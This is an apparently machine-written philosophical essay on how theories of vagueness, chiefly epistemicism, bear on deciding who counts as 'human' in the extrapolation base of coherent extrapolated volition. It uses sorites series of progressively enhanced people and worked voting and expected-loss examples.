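# Theories of vagueness and the question of who counts as human when an AI must decide

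## What is the AI asked to decide, and why is "human" a vague word?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a goal that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed for an AI far more capable than people. Such an AI should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought better. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* sketches this aim but does not explain how to build such a system.

Vagueness is a much older topic, from logic and the philosophy of language. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, things to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and some are in between. Vagueness matters for CEV because CEV draws on the wishes of humans, and "human" is a vague word. This causes little trouble at present, but it would cause more if people gradually replaced their brains and bodies with artificial parts. Some of them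 would then be borderline cases of "human", and an AI combining humanity's wishes would first have to decide how to treat them.

### From one person's wishes to everyone's

Yudkowsky begins with a man named Fred, who must choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision, but in another sense he wanted box B all along, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition." Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would choose if they knew more, thought faster and longer, were closer to the person they would like to be, and had developed in these ways among other people rather than alone.

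A person's wish to be better can change what the AI should count as something that person wants. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If the AI can predict that Fred would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred, it should not count Steve's death among the things Fred wants.

The "coherent" requirement is how the AI gets one goal from billions of volitions. Coherence increases as more of the extrapolated people want the same thing and want it strongly, and it decreases as others actively oppose it. Yudkowsky wants blocking to be easier than approving. He gives two examples in a later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Nearly all humans, however much they learned, would not want a machine to turn them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent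 that. They would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave toppings alone. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

All of these precautions deal with disagreement among people whose wishes the AI has already collected, but they don't determine whose wishes it should collect. The set of beings whose wishes go into the extrapolation is called the extrapolation base. Somebody has to choose it beforehand, because whether people agree depends on who is asked. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret endorses the argument that designers cannot leave this question of "standing" for the AI to work out. He would give standing to all sentient beings.

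### Whose wishes go in

In the 2004 paper, the base is "humanity's billions as they exist today". Yudkowsky adds that the majority could later extend citizenship to chimpanzees, so he seems to see the base as a first electorate that may admit others, rather than a judgment about who matters. His reasons for this base include fairness, since programmers deserve no larger say than anyone else, and peace, since people have less cause to fight over who builds the AI if everybody has a share in the outcome.

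The Arbital article defends the choice against narrower and wider ones. Extrapolating only the people who build or fund the AI would, in Yudkowsky's phrase, be being a jerk to everyone else. He also argues against including all mammals. If humans ought to give weight to animals, extrapolated humans will see this and act on it, whereas including mammals from the start would make the decision permanent even if it were a mistake. He adds that extrapolated animals might want very strange things, and humans might regret having given them a vote.

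The dead are harder to exclude, since their wishes would probably resemble those of the living. Yudkowsky excludes them for convenience, because "the people who are still alive" is a Schelling point, a solution many parties can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. If a supermajority of the living would want to include a dead person such as the physicist Leo Szilard, the AI can include him later. Young children, uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients whom doctors could one day revive are included from the start, because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if it ignored them, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

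The choice of "living humans" may not be simple. A comment beneath the article lists rival bases, including all humans who have ever lived and a scheme that weights people by their present influence, and the commenter does not think any of these is a strong Schelling point. Even someone who accepts "living humans" must still define both words. It is not clear that a frozen patient is alive. As for "human", Yudkowsky hesitates in the 2004 paper over infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. He worries about extrapolating them one by one. A six-month-old infant has no wish to grow up, and an AI that looked only at the infant's own mind might steer it away from adulthood. He leaves the question to the extrapolated majority. He also remarks that only genes and parents have the idea that "infants are destined to become humans", which is an odd thing to write about infants who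 are already in his extrapolation base, unless "human" has two senses.

Embryos, brain-dead patients and patients in a permanent vegetative state raise similar doubts. If surgeons have separated a patient's brain hemispheres, it is also unclear whether the patient counts once or twice. A cautious designer could start with living adults and let their extrapolated wishes settle the rest, but this only works once it is clear who the living adult humans are. Today's marginal cases probably have little effect on the result, because they are few beside billions of clear ones. That is much less safe to assume if enhancement becomes common, since people with the same enhancements may well want the same things, or if the clear cases are closely divided.

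If the AI arrives before the enhancements do, its first base will include almost no enhanced people. But CEV is what Yudkowsky calls an initial dynamic, a process meant mainly to determine what process should follow it. He expects later rounds to revisit who belongs in the base, and enhanced people would appear then.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and ordinary ignorance

Often we can't tell whether a word applies because we lack information, not because the word is vague. A distant figure may be a person or a robot, and a closer look will settle which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who might or might not be obese, judging by his appearance. His mother can settle the question by calculating his body mass index from his height and weight, so he is a borderline case only relative to judging by eye. Philosophers of vagueness are interested in absolute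 borderline cases, which no method of inquiry could settle.

*Vagueness*, J. Robert G. Williams's chapter for a handbook on the philosophy of language, contrasts two men. Williams cannot say whether Jimmy is bald, because he has never seen him. With Harry, one can count the hairs on his head, note where each of them grows, and still not know whether he is bald. The same problem could arise with a woman who has had half her nervous system replaced. Someone could read a complete record of her condition, including which neurons are biological and which are silicon, what she remembers, how she reasons, and whether she could have children, and still not know whether to call her human. A hidden fact may settle the matter, as one of the theories below says, but more tests would not reveal it.

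People also easily mistake ambiguity for vagueness. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean somebody's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can clear this up by saying which she meant. She cannot clear up the word's vagueness in the same way. If she announces that a child is anyone under eighteen, she is stipulating a meaning of her own, and other people's use of the word doesn't change. "Human" is both ambiguous and vague. In Yudkowsky's remark about infants it appears to mean something like a grown human mind, and in his description of the base it means a member of the species. A designer can choose between these meanings. But even if she writes "living member of the species *Homo sapiens*" into the specification, borderline cases remain, because nothing in the way biologists or anyone else use that phrase settles how much of an organism may be silicon.

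The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people leave criteria undeveloped where they see no need for a decision, so unfamiliar cases are especially likely to be borderline. We should expect this of a half-artificial brain, because nobody has yet needed to classify one.

Much of the dispute about vagueness concerns bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. The principle is harmless in arithmetic, but when applied to "Harry is bald" or "this woman is human", it means that there is a right answer even if nobody could ever find it.

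### From human to machine in small steps

A sorites series is a row of cases that runs from a clear case of a word to a clear non-case, with each case barely different from the next. *Soros* is Greek for "heap", and the best-known series consists of piles of grain that differ by one grain each. Williams uses a line of 10,001 men, in which the first has no hairs and each man has one more than the man before him, up to 10,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, the argument requires the cases to be ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, as height does for "tall".

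Writers who favour radical enhancement have unintentionally described such a series for "human". *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) sets out the course that many of them expect. Brain implants and life-extending medicines come first. Later, people replace the nervous system bit by bit with artificial components, or move their minds onto computers, and eventually gain the abilities of a superintelligent AI. Weir draws on Humanity+'s Transhumanist FAQ, which defines a posthuman as a being "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". The FAQ allows that someone might become posthuman through many small augmentations. A posthuman in this sense could be a borderline case of "human" rather than clearly non-human.

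So take a row of people. Person 0 has no artificial parts. Each person after that has one ten-thousandth more of the brain and body replaced, and a mind very slightly further from the ordinary. Person 10,000 has nothing biological left and a mind that no present-day human would recognise. (The strange mind matters. Some would say that a faithful artificial copy of a human is still human, so the series has to go on until the last case is beyond dispute.) The argument then goes:

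1. Person 0 is human.
2. For every number *n* from 0 to 9,999, if person *n* is human, then person *n* + 1 is human.
3. Therefore, person 10,000 is human.

The second premise is plausible because it sounds absurd to say that changing one ten-thousandth of a body, possibly too little for its owner to notice, could turn a human into something else. Yet applying the premise 10,000 times leads from a truth to a falsehood.

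The same reasoning works in reverse. Person 10,000 is not human. Restoring one ten-thousandth of its biological tissue would surely not make it human, so person 9,999 is not human either, nor is person 9,998. After 10,000 steps, it follows that person 0, an ordinary man or woman, is not human. An older version of the encyclopedia's *Sorites Paradox* has the matching argument for wheat, which starts from a single grain and concludes that no amount of wheat makes a heap. In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, "If person *n* + 1 is not human, then person *n* is not human" is equivalent to the conditional in premise 2, so the backward argument needs no new premise. An AI that accepted premise 2 could therefore conclude that every machine in the row belongs in the extrapolation base, or that no human being does, depending only on which end it started from.

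Rejecting the premise also creates a problem, because it implies a sharp boundary. In classical logic, if it is false that every step preserves humanity, then there is a number *n* such that person *n* is human and person *n* + 1 is not, though they differ by only one ten-thousandth of a body. Bivalence implies such a boundary more directly. If each of the 10,001 statements "person *n* is human" is either true or false, and the first is true and the last is false, then somewhere a true statement is immediately followed by a false one.

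Weir discusses a related puzzle, in which a "hemisphere upgrade" replaces half of someone's brain with silicon circuits, and asks whether the person who wakes up will be the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that this question could lack a definite answer, that any decision about how much continuity to require would be partly arbitrary, and that nothing of practical importance could therefore depend on it. Being the same person is different from being human, since someone might survive the operation as herself and no longer be clearly human. Parfit's conclusion about practical importance also does not apply to CEV, because once membership of the base depends on the word "human", a partly arbitrary decision about the word can change what the AI does to everybody.

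In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) names three of the most popular ways out of the paradox. Epistemicists think that "human" has a sharp boundary somewhere in the row, but that people cannot know where. Supervaluationists think that there are many admissible ways of making the word sharp, and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Degree theorists think that "person *n* is human" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, so its truth can decrease gradually along the row. Of the three groups, only epistemicists keep bivalence.

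### A numerical example

A case with votes makes it easier to compare what an AI would do under each theory. This one shortens the row to twelve stages of enhancement, numbered 0 to 11, and the AI has to choose between two policies, A and B. Stage 0 has 101 unenhanced people, all clearly human, of whom 56 favour A and 45 favour B. Stages 1 to 10 are borderline, with two people at each, and all 20 favour B. Anyone at stage 11 is clearly not human, so the base excludes their wishes.

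A sharp definition of "human" needs a cutoff, *c*, which is the last stage that counts as human and can be any whole number from 0 to 10. The definition includes the unenhanced and everyone at stages 1 to *c*, which adds 2*c* people to the base. Policy A always has 56 votes, and Policy B has 45 + 2*c*. For B to win, 45 + 2*c* must be greater than 56, so *c* must be at least 6. The base always has an odd number of members, so no cutoff produces a tie.

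| Cutoff *c* | People in the base | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 56 | 45 | A |
| 1 | 103 | 56 | 47 | A |
| 2 | 105 | 56 | 49 | A |
| 3 | 107 | 56 | 51 | A |
| 4 | 109 | 56 | 53 | A |
| 5 | 111 | 56 | 55 | A |
| 6 | 113 | 56 | 57 | B |
| 7 | 115 | 56 | 59 | B |
| 8 | 117 | 56 | 61 | B |
| 9 | 119 | 56 | 63 | B |
| 10 | 121 | 56 | 65 | B |

Policy A wins at the six cutoffs from 0 to 5, and policy B wins at the five from 6 to 10, even though each person's preference stays the same. The 20 borderline people are about a sixth of the 121, and whether the two at stage 6 are counted is enough to reverse the outcome.

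The numbers are illustrative and deliberately close. If 80 of the unenhanced were on the side of A, no cutoff would make a difference, and the AI could ignore the vagueness of "human" for this choice. The single row of stages is also a simplification. One person might have an artificial brain in a natural body and another a natural brain in an artificial body, and it is not obvious which is more enhanced. The borderline zone also would not begin at exactly stage 1 and end at exactly stage 10.

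Finally, majority voting is only a stand-in for CEV's own test of agreement. Yudkowsky writes that coherence "is not a simple question of a majority vote", and that a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 percent. An AI that followed his paper would quite possibly find no coherent wish in a split of 56 to 45 and leave both policies alone. But the result of his test, like that of a vote, depends on who is in the base, even with a more demanding threshold. Suppose the AI may act on a wish only if at least 95 percent of the base share it. If 97 of the 101 unenhanced people do, that is 96 percent and the AI acts. If the base also includes the two people at stage 1, who do not share the wish, the figure falls to 94 percent and the AI does nothing.

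## If "human" has a hidden sharp boundary, what should the AI do?

According to epistemicism, exactly one row of the voting table is correct. Some stage of enhancement is the last human one, and borderline cases puzzle us only because we do not know which stage it is. If it is stage 4, most living humans favour policy A, and an AI that chose B would have got a fact wrong.

The view had a few defenders in the 1960s and 1970s, and became a serious rival theory through Roy Sorensen's *Blindspots* (1988) and Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994). Williamson argues that if someone takes a heap of sand apart one grain at a time, it stops being a heap when one particular grain is removed. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe. Wright (1994) remarks in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that the view would seem hardly better than a superstition if Sorensen and Williamson had not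 tried to explain why such boundaries should exist and why we cannot find them.

### Why believe in a hidden line?

Bivalence would guarantee a sharp line, so Williamson needs a reason to think that bivalence holds for vague statements, and he argues that denying it leads to a contradiction. Take Vera, one of the two people at stage 6. The argument uses two principles about truth that sound trivial:

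- "Vera is human" is true if and only if Vera is human.
- "Vera is human" is false if and only if Vera is not human.

Now suppose the sentence is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the first principle implies that Vera is not human. Since it is not false, the second implies that it is not the case that Vera is not human. These results contradict each other.

Wright thinks that a believer in truth-value gaps can avoid the contradiction by accepting the first principle only in a weak form, on which each side is true whenever the other is. If "Vera is human" has no truth value, then the further statement that this sentence is true is false. The two sides then differ in status, so one cannot infer the falsity of one from the falsity of the other, as the contradiction requires. Wright also doubts that borderline cases involve gaps at all. If Vera is borderline, one competent speaker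 may call her human and another may call her not human, and neither need be mistaken. That is hard to reconcile with a theory on which both verdicts are untrue. He prefers to think that speakers have left the matter open.

A shorter argument for hidden facts avoids the word "true". *Williamson on Epistemicism* (Dorr 2005), a set of notes on the book, gives the argument for a man who is borderline thin. Applied to Vera, it starts from the premise that either she is human or she is not. We do not know that she is, and we do not know that she is not, so there is something we do not know. Anyone who thinks there is nothing to know must find a fault in the argument, and its first premise is an instance of excluded middle, the classical law that either a statement or its negation holds.

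Besides the contradiction, Williamson appeals to the advantages of keeping classical logic and the two principles about truth. *Précis of "Vagueness"*, his summary of the book, lists these as simplicity, clarity, power, past success and a good fit with well-confirmed theories in other fields. Wright quotes him as willing to keep the logic and the principles even if nobody could find a fallacy in the philosophical criticisms of them. This is a judgement about which theory is best overall, so a designer could accept it without thinking that anyone had proved that the line exists.

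Sorensen offers a more direct argument, about two identical clones who grow tall at the same rate, and it applies easily to enhancement. Twins with identical bodies have the same parts replaced at the same pace, but one begins a minute earlier. The twin who starts first should stop being human first. At some moment, then, one twin is human and the other is not, although they differ by only a minute of surgery. The head start could be a second, or less, so "human" must have a perfectly sharp boundary.

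Wright answers that starting first guarantees finishing first only if the end point is at least as precise as the starting point. "Is no longer human" is less precise than "has begun the replacements", which is nearly precise, so a tiny lead at the start may make no definite difference at the end. If he is right, only people who already think that "human" is precise will find the clone argument persuasive.

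### How could use fix a line that nobody drew?

Williamson holds that a community's overall use of a word fixes its boundary, whether or not anyone intends it to. On his view, "human" would have a sharp boundary in the enhancement series even though nobody has ever decided where it lies. As Mahtani puts it in *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order*, there is "one uniquely correct sharp interpretation of the language". Williamson compares the way use fixes a boundary to long-range weather, which depends on too many small causes for anyone to forecast. The boundary of "human" would likewise depend on countless remarks about amputees, cochlear implants, embryos and film cyborgs, almost all by people who weren't trying to define the word.

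There may be too few such remarks to settle every case. Williamson's rule is that a statement is false if nothing makes it true. Wright discusses a test of this rule in which we introduce the word "dommal" by stipulating only that it applies to all dogs and to nothing that isn't a mammal. Most people would say we haven't settled whether a cat is a dommal, but Williamson accepts that it isn't. Wright compares this to a hiring committee that agrees to interview Jones and to reject anyone without a doctorate, and then adjourns. It would be odd to conclude that Dr Smith, whom the committee has not yet discussed, will not get an interview.

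If our use of "human" settled nothing about stages 1 to 10, the default would make "is human" false of everyone there. The cutoff would be 0, policy A would come out best, and the AI would exclude 20 people only because nobody had talked about people like them. Our use probably does settle some of these cases, since nobody hesitates to call a man with a pacemaker human. But the default always works against people for whom there is little usage to go on.

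A default to falsity also cannot settle every case. Dorr asks whether we might stand in exactly the same relation to two candidates for what "Kilimanjaro" names, such as two stretches of land that differ by a few rocks. If the name refers to just one of them, the default does not explain why it refers to that one.

Wright regards reference as the deepest problem for epistemicism. He asks what in our use of "tall" could make it begin at exactly 5 feet 10 and 13/31 inches, say, rather than very slightly higher. Braun and Sider argue similarly in *Vague So Untrue* that if the facts that determine meaning are too coarse to secure sharp cutoffs, adding facts about the context will not help. The difficulty looks worse for "human" than for "tall", because people describe others of every height each day, but no one has met anybody at stage 6.

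Epistemicists reply that their critics overestimate how much of meaning comes from decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they suggest that some boundaries may be more eligible than others for a word to refer to, in which case the environment helps determine what the word refers to. The usual example is "water", which refers to a definite stuff whose nature its first users did not know. Wright thinks this example is little help, because people who talk about water intend to name whatever the stuff turns out to be and leave the details to investigation. Someone who says "stand roughly here" has no such intention about where "here" ends.

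"Human" falls between these. Speakers defer to biologists about which animals belong to a species, so its boundary might follow some natural division, such as the replacement of the last living neuron or the loss of the ability to have children. But a person could cross these divisions at different stages of the series, and we could not determine from biology alone which one is the boundary of "human".

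The epistemicist can still fall back on the default. At each stage, our use of the word either does enough to make "this person is human" true or it does not, and the boundary is the last stage at which it does. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain what counts as enough. Wright calls the position "an invitation to a kind of semantic mysticism". He concedes that if the arguments for sharp lines had worked, we would have to look for a theory of reference to match. That seems right, since there is very little reason to accept the mystery unless one is convinced that classical logic must apply to "human".

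### Why can't anyone find the line?

Suppose that the last human stage is in fact 6, and that a doctor named Tom has read Vera's complete medical record and correctly believes that she is human. Williamson would still deny that Tom knows this.

1. Knowledge requires more than being right. If Tom could easily have been wrong while forming his belief in the same way, then he was lucky, and lucky beliefs are not knowledge. Philosophers call this requirement safety.
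2. The boundary of "human" depends on exactly how people use the word, so small changes in their habits would move it. This is semantic plasticity.
3. People could easily have used the word a little more strictly than they do, and then the last human stage would have been 5.
4. Tom would not have noticed. He would have read the same record and thought "Vera is human" for the same reasons.
5. In that situation, his thought would have been false. So his actual belief is not safe, and he does not know that Vera is human.

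The same goes for somebody who correctly believes that a person at stage 7 is not human, because slightly more generous usage would have included stage 7. Beliefs about stage 0 are safe, because no small change in usage would move the line that far. Williamson calls the distance that knowledge requires between a case and the nearest error a margin for error. Williams points out in his handbook chapter that this explains why learning more about a borderline case does not help. Tom's trouble does not lie in the medical record, so rereading it or ordering more tests does not resolve it.

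Steps 2 and 3 bring in language because an ordinary margin for error isn't enough in Vera's case. Wright's row of canes, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last, illustrates an ordinary margin, which doesn't depend on language. Nobody can pick out by eye the last cane shorter than six feet, because any cane near that length could easily have been slightly longer or shorter without looking different. But if somebody in exactly Vera's condition is human, then presumably anyone in that condition would have to be. Tom's belief, if true, could then not have been false, so an ordinary margin for error would count it as safe. Dorr notes that the same problem arises for the claim that 100 grains can make a heap.

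Williamson therefore varies the meaning of the word and holds the person fixed. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he imagines two situations in which Jack's scalp is exactly the same. In one, "bald" means bald, and in the other it means bald*, a property with a slightly stricter standard. "Jack is bald" can be true in the first and false in the second, though native speakers couldn't tell the two meanings apart.

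Wright objects that margins for error explain why we cannot know where the line is, but not why we cannot know where it isn't. Even if nobody could know that the line falls between stages 6 and 7, we still need a reason why nobody could know that it doesn't fall between stages 4 and 5. Semantic plasticity seems to supply one, provided that a small change in usage could have put the line there.

Another of his objections is harder to answer and matters more for an AI. Williamson's argument relies on the fact that people can know only what is true. But people can have good reasons for a false belief, so the argument does not by itself explain why nobody seems to have a good reason to prefer one location for the boundary over another. An AI that has to act could do so without knowing where the boundary is if it had such a reason.

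Sorensen later explained our ignorance differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that a borderline statement is true or false without anything in the world making it so, which would leave an investigator nothing to detect. One attraction of this idea is that it also applies to vague thoughts in a mind that shares no language with anybody, where no community's habits could shift. A very capable AI might be able to get past either obstacle, but I will assume for now that it can't.

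### Choosing without knowing the cutoff

Williamson (2016) mentions a council that charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place. Whether the person must pay a large fine might depend on the meaning of "heap". For an epistemicist, a court's ruling on whether the sand was a heap is right or wrong, just as a ruling on who drove the lorry would be.

The AI is in the same position. If the last human stage is 6 and the AI stops at 3, it leaves six humans out of the extrapolation base. If it continues to 8, it includes four beings who are not human. Either would be a mistake, even though nobody could show the AI that it was. Some mistakes would be harmless. If the true cutoff is 2 and the AI uses 4, it wrongly includes four beings but still correctly chooses A.

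People often have to act without knowing the relevant facts. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams describes someone who may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. In one version, he no longer remembers whether he promised. In another, he remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous and he was drunk enough to make it a borderline case of promising. If epistemicism is true, the second case is just like the first, because there is a fact about whether he promised and he doesn't know it. Whatever theory covers how to act under ordinary uncertainty will then apply.

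Dunaway (2017), in *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning*, proposes such a rule for cases where moral words are vague: maximise expected moral value. He argues that nobody can avoid these cases and that the rule gives determinate advice, though the advice depends on which theory of vagueness is correct. For an epistemicist AI, the unknown quantity is the cutoff, *c*. The AI gives each possible cutoff a credence, a number from 0 to 1 that measures its confidence. It then works out the expected loss of each policy and picks the policy with the smaller one:

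expected loss of a policy = the sum, over all cutoffs *c*, of (credence in *c*) × (loss from that policy if *c* is the true cutoff)

Suppose the AI gives each of the eleven cutoffs a credence of 1/11. Policy A is correct at the six cutoffs from 0 to 5, so it is correct with probability 6/11, or about 55 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the AI should choose A. Now suppose A is hard to reverse, so that wrongly choosing A does 3 units of harm and wrongly choosing B does only 1.

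- Choosing A is wrong with probability 5/11, so its expected loss is 3 × 5/11 = 15/11, or about 1.36.
- Choosing B is wrong with probability 6/11, so its expected loss is 1 × 6/11 = 6/11, or about 0.55.

The AI picks B even though its purpose is to carry out humanity's wishes and most humans probably oppose B. With these losses, B has the smaller expected loss whenever the AI's credence that A is correct is below 3/4. People normally treat lopsided risks the same way, as when they insure houses that will probably never burn down.

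An AI that follows CEV is supposed to learn what matters from the people in the base, but here it needs to know how bad each mistake would be before it knows who those people are. It could take that judgment from the 101 clear cases, or its designers could make it. Either way, some people would influence the decision before the AI had settled whether others were entitled to a say.

Williams raises the further difficulty of whether the uncertainty is factual (about how known principles apply) or normative (about which principles are correct). He imagines someone choosing between an action with an expected value of 0.8 and an outcome whose value is 1 if some vague description fits it and 0 if not. The person thinks the description is as likely to fit as not. If the uncertainty is factual, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so the other action is better. But Williams believes that people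 should set normative uncertainty aside when they work out what to do. If the uncertainty is normative, then, the outcome's value is simply 1 or 0, and because the person cannot tell which, he cannot tell what he ought to do.

If the AI's instruction is to serve living humans and it does not know exactly who they are, its uncertainty looks factual. Williams is inclined to treat vagueness in moral rules as factual uncertainty too, but he says he knows of no compelling argument on either side. He also doubts that moral words are plastic in the way Williamson's explanation requires. This doubt would matter if the AI had to decide who ought to count rather than who is human. If the uncertainty turned out to be normative, the calculation above would not apply. The AI ought to choose A if the cutoff is 5 or lower and B if it is higher, but it could not find out which.

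### Where do the credences come from?

Epistemicism implies only that one of the eleven cutoffs is correct, so the credence of 1/11 for each was an assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an argument for giving every candidate some credence. Suppose the AI gives none to any of them. It should then be willing to bet against each cutoff at any odds. But if one of the eleven is correct, the AI is certain to lose one of these bets, even if nobody can ever say which. So its credences must add up to 1.

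The same reasoning suggests an explanation of the sorites paradox. In the long row of 10,001 people, the chance that any one step crosses the line is tiny, and people naturally round it down to zero. If they do this at every step, they rule out a line that must be somewhere. Williams's handbook chapter gives a reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Each ticket in a large lottery also has a tiny chance of winning, yet everyone is comfortable with the thought that one of them will win, while hardly anyone is comfortable with the thought that someone in the row is the last human.

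Some philosophers think this discomfort is evidence against such credences. Nicholas Smith holds that we cannot even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair, and Hartry Field denies that a rational man can fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age. A simple explanation of these reactions is that anyone who understands "old" knows there is no such threshold. Stephen Schiffer accepts that people have partial beliefs about borderline cases but thinks these beliefs do not obey the usual laws of probability. He says that if Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, we should be as confident that he is both as that he is either one. An AI whose partial beliefs worked like this could not add up its credences as in the calculation above.

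Even with ordinary probabilities, the result depends heavily on how the AI distributes them. Giving each stage equal credence isn't necessarily neutral, because the stages may not be equally far apart. Suppose Vera, at stage 6, has replaced 80 percent of her body. An AI that spread its credence evenly over percentages, from 0 to 100, would think it 80 percent likely that the line comes before her. Since that is above 3/4, it would choose A. If she had replaced only 30 percent, the same method would lead it to choose B.

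Williamson's default to falsity might also give the AI a reason to favour low cutoffs, since it counts against people whom our use of "human" does not clearly cover. Favouring them slightly is enough to change the decision. If the AI's credences in cutoffs 0 to 10 are in the proportions 11, 10, 9 and so on down to 1, the cutoffs that favour A receive 51/66, or about 77 percent, and the AI switches to A. The AI could try to improve these credences by studying how people talk about enhancement, but it would still need to know how strongly each pattern of use supports each cutoff, and epistemicists have no formula for that.

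The AI might decline to settle on exact credences. Williams describes a model of uncertainty in which a person keeps a set of credences open. If the AI thought that anything from 50 to 80 percent was reasonable for "A is correct", B would be the better choice at the lower figures and A at the highest. It would then need a further rule to choose between A and B. If Wright is correct that speakers have left the matter open, there is no hidden fact about where the line is, so none of these figures measures the chance that such a fact holds.

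## Could a very capable AI find the boundary?

The calculation with credences assumed that the AI, like us, cannot find out which cutoff is correct. But Williamson writes in *Vagueness* that an epistemicist has no special reason to assert or deny that a being with far greater cognitive powers than ours could know whether a borderline thin man is thin. His theory concerns what human speakers can find out, and the abilities of "creatures outside the speech community are simply not to the point". So Vera, at stage 6, might be a borderline case for us but a clear one for the AI, which could then count the votes without credences.

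Kerr and Scharp argue in *The End of Vagueness* (2022) that even people may soon be able to find such boundaries with the help of AI. They read the epistemicist's "nobody can know" like "nobody can travel to another solar system", which means that it is beyond our present technology, and technology changes. They point to companies such as Google and Facebook, which record people's words and behaviour on a vast scale to sell advertising. When Williamson wrote in 1994, it was safe to assume that nobody would ever have such records.

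### Four reasons for our ignorance

Kerr and Scharp find four separate reasons in Williamson's book why we cannot know the truth about a borderline case:

1. Nobody can survey how everyone uses the word.
2. Its boundary could easily have been elsewhere, because of semantic plasticity.
3. Nobody knows how use determines meaning. Williamson says there is no algorithm for working out one from the other, and that the line between truth and falsity need not fall where majority agreement ends.
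4. People make mistakes, for example about how large somebody is, and we may be unable to separate these from correct uses.

Their main reply is that Williamson has the wrong evidence in mind. He supposes that a great many of the things people say with a word help determine its meaning. Linguists test semantic theories, which are formal accounts of what sentences mean, against much less, mostly speakers' judgements about which sentences entail, contradict or mean the same as others. For instance, anyone who accepts "he buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight" will also accept "he buttered the bread in the kitchen". The philosopher Donald Davidson explained this by treating both sentences as descriptions of an event, and his theory became influential partly because it gets such entailments right.

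If judgements of this kind fix meaning, the last three reasons look much weaker. Linguists' theories already show how meaning depends on use. The judgements are also stable. To change what "break" means, speakers would have to do something as drastic as accepting "Heather broke the window" while refusing to accept "the window broke". Somebody who mistakes a window for a door still accepts the same entailments, so the mistake doesn't matter. Only the first reason is left, and the companies are already collecting the data. Kerr and Scharp add that slightly reducing the vagueness of one word would be enough to refute epistemicism.

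Kerr and Scharp propose technological epistemicism, the view that vagueness is ignorance of sharp boundaries and that better data and methods can reduce it. An epistemicist could respond that vagueness is then coming to an end, because it was supposed to be ignorance that nobody could overcome. Kerr and Scharp prefer to say that it still exists but can shrink. They don't claim to know that their view is true, and they suspect that it covers only some cases. One shade may be a borderline case of "red" merely because nobody has studied our use of the word closely enough, and more data would help there. It wouldn't help with shades that our use may leave unsettled, or for which the world itself may be indeterminate.

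### The Ultimate Dictionary

Kerr and Scharp illustrate their view with an imaginary phone app, the Ultimate Dictionary. You point your phone at a wall and ask whether it is mauve. The app takes account of the lighting and the conversation you are having, and answers that the wall is lavender. It might work by answering questions in ordinary language, or by combining many classifiers, programs that learn to sort things from labelled examples. Or it might construct its own semantic theory, much as some existing programs work out equations of motion from the positions and speeds of objects. Nobody has built the app, but Kerr and Scharp think it is possible and probably not far off. They think an epistemicist who disagrees has to explain what would prevent it.

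Their more realistic example is an unidentified plant. Experts know its genetics and biochemistry but still can't classify it. A program that has learned from experts' earlier classifications then correctly identifies it as an orchid, and the word "orchid" becomes a little less vague. The experts were missing facts about how people use the word, whereas in ordinary botany they would be missing a fact about the plant.

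People would still have to believe the program. Suppose a hospital's algorithm recommends leaving a patient untreated. His family will not be satisfied to hear that the recommendation came from an algorithm, or that the algorithm's decisions are best for the community overall, since the hospital could tell anybody that. They will want the reasons for this decision. Kerr and Scharp expect people to be equally demanding about verdicts on what their own words mean, so they give the app an "Explain Answer" button. The button could run a method such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a verdict. The inputs might be the narrowness of the leaves and the colour of the flowers for the orchid, and the number of living neurons and way of reasoning for Vera. Without such explanations, people may not believe the verdicts, and on most accounts of knowledge, people cannot know something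 they do not believe.

### What entailments leave open

The argument is much less convincing for "human" than for "break". Speakers accept that nobody is both human and not human, and that if the more enhanced of two twins is human, so is the less enhanced one. All eleven cutoffs in the voting example are consistent with both judgements, so an AI that collected every judgement of this kind still could not rule out any of them.

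Kerr and Scharp consider a similar objection that knowing a word's entailments is different from knowing its extension (the set of things it applies to). They reply that semantic theories give words definite extensions too. But a theory in Davidson's style does this with a clause such as "'human' applies to something if and only if it is human". That clause is correct wherever the boundary lies, so it cannot help anyone find the boundary.

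Kerr and Scharp sometimes also include how speakers classify things in the evidence. This bears on the boundary, and an AI could ask millions of people about somebody in Vera's condition. But Kerr and Scharp also say that only a substantial change in these patterns would change a word's meaning, and the difference between a cutoff of 5 and a cutoff of 6 may depend on a much smaller difference in use. If such small differences don't affect meaning, it is hard to see what makes one cutoff correct and the other incorrect. If they do, the boundary is as easy to move as Williamson thought.

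However, an AI might still be able to find a boundary that is easily moved. Vera's doctor, Tom, would not have noticed if people had used the word slightly more strictly, but an AI that monitored everybody's use would have noticed and could have changed its answer, so its belief could be safe where Tom's was not.

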